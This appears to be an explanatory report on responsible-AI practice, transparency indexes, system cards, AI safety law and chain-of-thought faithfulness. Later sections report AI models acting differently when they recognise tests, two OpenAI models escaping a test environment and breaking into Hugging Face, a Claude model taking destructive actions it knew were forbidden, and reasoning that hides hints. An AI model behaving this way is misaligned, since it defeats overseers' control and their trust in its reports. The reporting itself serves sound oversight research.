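
Google's disputes became public because employees leaked documents, signed letters or resigned. Most work on AI principles is less visible. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, 2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of the people who do this work, published between 2019 and August 2025. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. Two of them recorded each study's methods and findings, and the whole team grouped these into themes.

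| Area | Earlier studies | Studies since about 2023 | What still goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness and training | Many developers did not think fairness or explainability concerned them | Staff in many roles can explain why these matter | More than 120 papers report too little expertise or training |
| Roles and support | Individual volunteers did most of the work | Companies employ specialists | More than 120 papers report that companies give other AI work priority |
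| Documentation | Often missing or piecemeal | More standardised, and part of some employees' performance targets | Teams use different standards, and nobody clearly owns the task |
| Explainability | Staff improvised | Companies set formal goals and run internal audits | Staff misread explanations or trust them too much |
| Tools and guidelines | Few people had used or heard of them | Many people use and adapt them | More than 100 papers find them too general for the job |

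The improvement in explainability is relevant to the claim that XAI makes AI more responsible. Some companies now adapt SHAP and LIME to show each audience the factors it cares about. In healthcare and finance, developers are increasingly explicitly responsible for designing explanations and checking them with experts in the field.

But people who have a technique may not use it well. In a 2020 study, data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour. In a 2023 study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then tried to use the ones they picked to justify the model. Amsterdam's developers, by contrast, gave a reason for choosing their measure.

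Specialists in responsible AI most often complain about a lack of support. They often have to work to product teams' schedules, which leave time for only a superficial test. Several studies describe burnout, and others report that people moved to better-funded work. Start-ups have the most difficulty, because a company that may run out of money in six months is unlikely to delay a launch for a bias test. Review boards that could bring in outsiders are rare, and those that exist often lack clear authority, as Google's council did.

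Tools often fit poorly because their makers did not design them for a particular product or stage of work. Most fairness toolkits check a finished model's predictions, but choices about the problem and the data can cause bias much earlier. Only 19 of the 161 papers proposed something for a specific use or stage. One was an impact assessment template that researchers designed with developers and compliance staff to fit both the AI Act and those groups' existing work.

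The review has several weaknesses as evidence of what companies do:

- **Method:** Researchers relied on interviews in 106 of the studies. Only three papers reported observing people at work through contextual inquiry, and only two included controlled experiments. An employee who says that her company tests for bias may be describing its policy and not its practice.
- **Comparison over time:** Later studies mostly questioned different people from earlier ones, so some of the apparent progress may reflect who agreed to take part. One exception interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they also thought that AI ethics had become more important.
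- **Geography:** Most participants came from Western countries, and only nine papers included anyone from Asia. Deng and colleagues are inconsistent about the United States, giving its share of studies as about 80% in one place and 38% in another.
- **Authorship:** Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research. Microsoft created Fairlearn, one of the toolkits whose wider use the review counts as progress. The authors nevertheless report a great deal that reflects badly on the industry.
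- **Coverage:** Most of the studies concern older predictive models. They reveal little about laboratories such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which the authors recommend studying next.

Deng and colleagues also warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and paperwork without changing its products. This resembles the ethics washing that Metzinger described, except that the staff involved may be sincere. New job titles and longer documents are therefore weak evidence of progress unless someone can identify a decision they changed.

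### Whether a code of ethics changes decisions

A controlled experiment can test whether a written principle changes people's decisions, which interviews cannot do. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a large professional body for computer scientists.

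In one study, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers read eleven short stories that each ended in an ethical decision. Explicitly telling some participants to consider the ACM's code of ethics had no observable effect on their answers compared with those of a control group.

The experiment is better at ruling out a large effect than a small one. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 84 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of only about 20 percentage points or more on a single yes-or-no question. The decisions were also hypothetical. A developer under pressure from her manager might find a code of ethics more useful than someone answering a questionnaire would, because she could cite it when she refused.

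Controlled tests remain rare, and Deng and colleagues' review includes only two. The result still gives companies reason to doubt that publishing principles and emailing them to staff will change the decisions staff make.

### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, explained why principles might have so little effect in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). He observed that AI guidelines had converged on principles much like those of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Principles have worked fairly well in medicine, so it was tempting to expect the same for AI. Mittelstadt argued that AI development lacked four things that make them work for doctors:

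- **A common aim:** Doctors share the goal of promoting their patients' health and have a duty to put patients' interests first. AI developers usually work for companies that also have to serve their owners, and they have no comparable duty to the people their systems affect.
- **A professional history:** Medicine has long-established norms of good conduct. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no shared tradition that defines what a good developer does.
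- **Proven methods:** Hospitals have ethics committees, review boards and past cases that help them turn a principle into a decision. AI companies had few tested equivalents.
- **Accountability:** A doctor who breaks the rules can lose her licence or face a lawsuit for malpractice. A developer who ignores her company's principles normally faces no penalty from her profession.

Agreement on a word such as "fairness" can hide disagreement about what it requires. Mittelstadt proposed, among other measures, licensing the developers of high-risk systems and paying more attention to the ethics of organisations, because individual developers rarely control what their employer sells.

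Google's history supports much of this. Liguori, a Google employee, could appeal only to the company's own principles, which it had already revised. A doctor whose hospital orders her to harm a patient can appeal to a duty that the hospital did not create and cannot remove.

The comparison has weakened in one respect since 2019, because authorities will be able to fine companies that break the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems once those rules apply. The Act exempts purely military systems, which limits its relevance to Google's work for the Pentagon.

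Defenders of AI principles commonly reply that principles guarantee nothing but are useful for what they make possible. They can lay the groundwork for law, as the HLEG's guidelines did for the AI Act. Employees can also invoke them, as the signatories of the letter about Gebru did. Deng and colleagues found that some practitioners first realised that responsible AI mattered when their company introduced a policy on it.

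Law gives practitioners more leverage than company principles do. In many of the reviewed studies, practitioners persuaded managers to fund their work by citing regulation, sometimes before it applied. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025) reports interviews with nine practitioners, many of whom described limited enforcement of ethical standards. Several wanted common rules like those in the AI Act. Employees can also invoke a company's principles, but Google could disregard its own in 2020 and 2026 with little legal risk.

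### Disagreement about what a principle requires

Researchers often call the difference between what a company promises and what it does the principle-practice gap. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) question the term's implication that everyone understands the principle and somebody has failed to carry it out. They interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems against human trafficking, including police, researchers and people from companies and survivor support organisations. All of them wanted to stop exploitation, so a lack of ethical commitment could not easily explain why they acted differently.

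The interviewees interpreted privacy, for example, in very different ways. One interviewee's organisation built a chatbot for people who might be victims and assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder. The chatbot therefore has no accounts, does not collect internet addresses, resets after two hours of inactivity and has a quick-exit button. Another interviewee, who searches online data for evidence of trafficking, took privacy to mean protecting the data they already held, but was otherwise willing to use any data that might expose exploitation.

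Both could truthfully say they respected privacy. Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that people learn what a principle means from their profession and organisation, so some harms are obvious to them and others are hard to see. For example, an investigator asked whether demographic indicators could lead to racial profiling had almost nothing to add. On this view, more training in the same principles would help less than a procedure that brings affected people's knowledge into the design.

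Other interviews fit the usual idea of a gap quite well. A researcher building a tool to detect forced labour thought responsible development required close contact with its future users, but had neither the money nor the connections to arrange it. A technology developer said ethics was the concern of whoever applied a system, not whoever built it. The study is small, relies on the interviewees' own accounts and did not include survivors.

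The two explanations call for different remedies. If a company's engineers and lawyers mean different things by "fair", the company should settle on a measure and give its reasons, as Amsterdam did. If they agree but have no time to test, it should postpone the deadline. Neither explanation fits Google's weapons pledge very well, because the wording was fairly clear and the company could have kept the pledge but decided to remove it.

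### OpenAI's changing vocabulary

Companies can also change the wording of their promises. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examined 424 articles on OpenAI's website from December 2015 to July 2025. Only 16 of them (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related word, and 11 of those used it just once. The article that used it most announced a new chief compliance officer, and the word appeared there as part of his previous job title at Uber.

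| Word and its variants | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Responsible | 8 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| Alignment | 5 | 4 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Risk | 19 | 12 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Safe | 121 | 24 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |

In 2024 OpenAI used "safe" and its variants 98 times as often as "ethics". Research papers by its staff were more likely to mention ethics, and 31 of 180 did. Two of the three papers that used the word most had outside co-authors. Wilfley and colleagues argue that the company absorbed ethics into safety and alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend). They think this favours technical staff and compliance specialists over social scientists and the people whom AI affects.

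The counts support a narrower conclusion, which is that OpenAI's discussion of safety and risk grew while its mentions of ethics stayed rare rather than declining. The counts are also totals, so they tend to be higher for every word in years with more or longer articles. They also combine different meanings of the same word. "Policy", for example, appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly as a technical term for the rule a system uses to choose its actions.

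Wilfley and colleagues report significant ethics washing, but they did not compare OpenAI's words with its conduct, which they leave to future research. A company could treat people fairly while writing about safety, or neglect both fairness and safety while writing about ethics. The newer vocabulary may even be easier to check in places. If a company promises to test a model for a particular danger, outsiders can ask for the results. They have much less to ask for when it promises to "uphold the highest ethical standards", as OpenAI did in an article about a medical assistant.

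## What developers of the largest AI models disclose

A company's promise to test its AI models is of little use to outsiders who cannot see how it built the models or what the tests found. Developers of the largest models publish a good deal about their tests, much less about their training data, and very little about what happens after release. The EU and California now require some disclosure by law, but as of December 2026, neither appears to have penalised a developer. The models can also write out their reasoning, but experiments show that this text often omits factors that changed the answer.

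### How the transparency index works

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on broad data and that people then use for many different tasks. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude are examples. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored the developers of such models since 2023, when *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced the method. The latest edition is by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point:

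- 34 indicators cover what went into the model, such as the five largest sources of licensed data.
- 30 cover the model itself, such as its size, its abilities and the results of risk tests.
- 36 cover its use, such as how many people use it and how the developer enforces its rules.

Two members of the team score each indicator separately and then discuss any disagreement. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions. Each developer sees its draft score and can correct it or disclose more, which raised scores by almost ten points on average.

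All indicators count equally, so a developer gets the same credit for publishing its terms of use as for disclosing how much data it used. For some indicators, it can also get the point by stating that it lacks the information and naming the company that has it, such as a cloud provider that knows how much energy the training used.

| Edition | Developers | Average | Highest score | Lowest score |
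|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) | 12 (Amazon) |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 (BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, for a joint model) | 33 (Adept) |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 (IBM) | 14 (Midjourney and xAI) |

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* does not seem to have a 2026 edition. The project's website (Stanford CRFM, 2025) presents the December 2025 edition as current, so reports of an average score of 40 for 2026 are probably repeating the 2025 result. Wan and colleagues give two different 2025 scores for Anthropic (43 and 46) and for Meta (28 and 31). Their average of 40.69 is correct only with the higher score for each company.

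### Why the averages are hard to compare

The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, but the team had changed almost everything about how it measured. In 2023 the team collected public information itself. In 2024 developers wrote reports about their own practices and revealed many things they had never published, which explains much of that year's rise. In 2025 only seven developers wrote reports, and the team prepared reports for the other six with some help from an AI agent. Those six averaged 25 points and the seven averaged 54, partly because a company's own staff can disclose facts that no outsider could find.

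The team also wrote 55 new indicators, kept nine unchanged and made several of the others stricter. In 2024, for example, a developer earned a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised the model for.

The team also scored a different set of developers. The average for the nine it scored in both years fell only from about 55 to 49, so roughly two thirds of the 17-point drop reflects which developers the team chose. The stricter questions may explain some of the rest. Two of the nine, IBM and Writer, improved considerably.

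The best evidence of a real decline comes from the nine unchanged indicators. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), but gave no figure for its 2025 model. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but did not name a supplier in 2025. I would use the index mainly to see what each developer disclosed in a given year, and trust the trend only where a company stopped answering a question that had not changed.

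### What stays undisclosed

The averages for each subject in 2025 show a pattern that the total score hides.

| Subject | Average share of points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for users | 69% | All 13 developers listed permitted and prohibited uses |
| Capabilities | 40% | Twelve published test results, but only two published the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests |
| Risks | 32% | Four published the results of risk tests when they released the model |
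| Sources of training data | 31% | Only IBM named the data it had licensed |
| Impact | 29% | Four developers earned no points |
| Computing power | 26% | Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much the final training run used |
| Amount and kinds of use | 25% | Nobody published detailed figures on the amount of use |
| Properties of training data | 15% | Eight developers earned no points |

Secrecy about training data also makes the test scores that developers publish less informative. If a model's training data included the questions in a test, a high score may show only that the model memorized the answers. No developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

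The gap in disclosure after release matters most to the people the models affect. A developer may publish how often its model answered medical questions correctly in a test, but the public also needs to know how many people ask it for medical advice and how often the advice harms them. Anthropic went further than most by publishing an analysis of a million conversations with Claude, but it did not disclose Claude's total usage.

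Google told the team that exact figures on computing power could reveal trade secrets and help attackers work out how it builds its models. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their data. However, IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model and still sells the model.

IBM's example is weaker evidence than it seems, however. IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million, so a competitor who copied its methods would gain much less than one who copied Google's. IBM also sells to businesses, which want assurances about data before they build on a model. The security argument for secrecy is weaker than the commercial one, since Google and Anthropic both disclosed how they protect their models against theft, where secrecy would be easier to defend.

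Two newer studies focus on the period after release. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine developers on what they disclose once a model is in use. The average was 16.4 points, or 44% of the maximum, and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. OpenAI came first although it had scored below average in the 2025 index, so a company's rank depends heavily on the questions asked. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 organisations, warns that commitments and laws increasingly direct information to private channels. Private disclosure can still support accountability if a regulator reads it and asks questions, but journalists and researchers cannot notice what the regulator missed.

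### From model cards to system cards

Most of what developers publish about a model appears in a document that accompanies its release. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues proposed the first widely used format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card was to be one or two pages long and state who built the model, what it was for, which uses to avoid, what data went into it and how well it worked for different groups. One example card, for a smile detector, gave separate error rates for men and women and for older and younger people.

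OpenAI published a system card of about 60 pages with GPT-4 in 2023. A system card describes a developer's tests of a model, the model's known limits and risks, and the filters and rules around it. By 2026 these documents had become much longer. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an outside reader's review, calls a card of more than 200 pages normal for Anthropic.

Longer cards still omit some of the information included in the 2019 format. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic did not disclose the size, architecture, training data or training methods of Claude Mythos 5, despite publishing a lengthy system card. The added pages mostly cover dangerous abilities and behaviour, which were hardly a concern for a smile detector.

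Outsiders may have difficulty verifying some of the results in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The two products use the same underlying model, but Fable, the public version, has additional classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, on almost all of the company's cybersecurity tests. Some of these tests use public material, such as OSS-Fuzz, a project that searches open-source software for bugs, but an outsider who repeated them with Fable might be testing the classifiers rather than the model.

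Anyone can pay to use Fable, so outsiders can check its everyday behaviour and its scores on public tests that the classifiers don't affect. Anthropic also cites tests by METR, an independent evaluator, whose findings agreed with one of Anthropic's risk assessments. These tests deserve more weight than internal ones because METR could publicly object if Anthropic misreported them.

Readers have to trust Anthropic's overall ratings and its account of its internal tests, including that it reported all the relevant ones. In this card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. This suggests that it does not publish only flattering results. Readers can follow the reasons for the rating, but they cannot tell whether it should have been "moderate".

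Models can also recognise tests, a problem that publishing more would not solve. In the card for the earlier Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model showed awareness of being evaluated at significant rates and did not always put it into words. A model may behave better when it suspects a test, so a good result could be accurate and complete but still a poor guide to how the model behaves in real use.

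### What the law requires

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found the same four measures for developers in all nine of the laws, bills and voluntary frameworks it examined: writing a safety framework, publishing at least part of it, assessing their models' risks and reducing those risks. The laws differ more in which body receives the information and what that body can do.

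| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Providers of general-purpose models, with more for the most powerful models | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with more for those with revenue above $500 million | Largely the same developers as in California |
| What they must publish | A summary of the training data | A safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model | A safety framework and transparency reports |
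| Forum | The European Commission's AI Office | The Office of Emergency Services for incident reports; the attorney general for penalties | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general for penalties |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Enforcement by early December 2026 | Formal requests for information; no known fine | No known penalty | None, because it takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

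In the EU, the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation for the AI Office and give information to companies that build on their models. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The public receives much less, mainly a summary of the training data. A voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, sets out how to comply. Signatories need only consider whether to publish their documentation. By late 2025, seven of the 13 developers in the index had signed the whole code, xAI had signed part of it, and Meta had refused to sign.

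The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines. The maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* contrasts California's penalties with the much larger ones in SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. SB 1047 would have required annual independent audits and set fines of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. If the computing power cost $200 million, a first fine could have reached $20 million.

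SB 53 is also stronger because it makes a large developer's own published framework enforceable. The state can penalise the developer for breaking its framework or for making materially false statements about following it. The developer may change the framework but must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. No law required Google to give a reason when it dropped its pledge on weapons. SB 53 would not restore that pledge, which concerned military use, but it requires large developers to explain changes to their promises about catastrophic risk.

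New York's law is similar to California's. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that a developer in New York will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and that New York's regulator can write more detailed rules. California shortens its deadline to 24 hours when people are in imminent danger.

An incident in July 2026 tested these arrangements. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

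California's law did not cover the incident, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. The law's definitions may explain the gap. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* lists the incidents that developers must report, such as the theft of model weights that leads to injury or death, or a catastrophic risk that materializes. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A break-in that injures nobody can fall well below that threshold and still be a warning that a regulator needs.

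The Commission has been more active. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the first real test of the rules, and in November *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. In Bovens's terms, an actor now has to answer a forum's questions, but the Commission, as the forum, has not yet publicly passed judgment.

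Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend California's approach, which lets companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies a way to check it. They argue that lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people unprotected, and that disclosure produces evidence for better laws later. They accept that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents.

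I think it is reasonable to start with disclosure, but so far the state has done much more to require disclosure than to verify what developers disclose. Legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act before the bills became law, though Illinois has since required it.

### What a model's written reasoning leaves out

None of these documents explains why a model gave a particular answer. Shapley values and counterfactuals are better suited to explaining a credit score, which is one number based on a few inputs, than an essay based on thousands of words. Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Users might reasonably take this text for an explanation of the answer.

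In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects how it reached its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with one of six kinds of hint about the answer. One kind was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and another was a message that supplied the answer and said that someone had obtained it through unauthorised access. When a model switched to the suggested option, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint, and adjusted for answers that would have changed by chance.

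Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, did so in 39%. For hints that involved unauthorised information or exploiting the grading, the figures were 20% and 29%. Claude's unfaithful explanations averaged about 2,100 tokens and its faithful ones about 1,400, so it had not left out the hint to be brief. Further training that rewarded correct answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set.

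The experiment relied on planted hints, which are rare in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models without hints, using pairs of questions such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. Some models answered "yes" to both and gave a plausible argument each time. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on.

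Later work suggests that faithfulness depends on the task. METR's staff repeated the Anthropic experiment with hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing, and the reasoning then nearly always mentioned the hint. A simple hint can change an answer without any written steps, so it is less surprising when the text omits it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews research showing that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. It distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, because reasoning can appear faithful but omit a factor that a supervisor needed to know about.

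*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how open-weight models, which anyone can download, may give final answers that differ from their reasoning. A model may acknowledge a hint in its reasoning but leave it out of the answer, which is often the only part people read.

Written reasoning therefore helps developers look for problems, because they can investigate suspicious steps, but it is much weaker as proof that nothing was wrong. A bank that used such a model to assess loans could not simply send applicants the model's written reasoning, because EU law requires an account of the procedure "actually applied", and the reasoning might not describe that procedure.

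### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research studies a network's internal workings instead of the text it produces. When a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, h. Researchers can compare these numbers for texts that involve a concept and texts that do not, and so find a direction, v, that tracks the concept. If v has length 1, they can remove the concept from the model's processing by replacing h with:

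h′ = h − (h · v)v

Researchers can suppress the direction, or internal pattern, that represents "this is a test" and see whether the model behaves differently. If it behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour probably depended in part on recognising the test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes sections on measuring the model's unvoiced awareness of tests and on inhibiting the internal patterns behind that awareness.

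The later card for Claude Mythos 5 has a clear example of such evidence in a published risk assessment. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic analysed the model's internal workings and concluded that it was aware these actions were transgressive while it carried them out. This affects the remedy, because clearer instructions may help if a model deletes files through a misunderstanding, but they will do less if it already represents the deletion as forbidden.

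"Aware" is Anthropic's interpretation of numerical patterns. A pattern that appears when a model breaks a rule might track the topic of rule-breaking in the conversation rather than a judgment about the model's own action. Suppressing the pattern can help distinguish these possibilities, but requires access to the neural network. Independent researchers can run these tests on open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so they cannot repeat its analysis of Mythos 5 unless the company gives them access.
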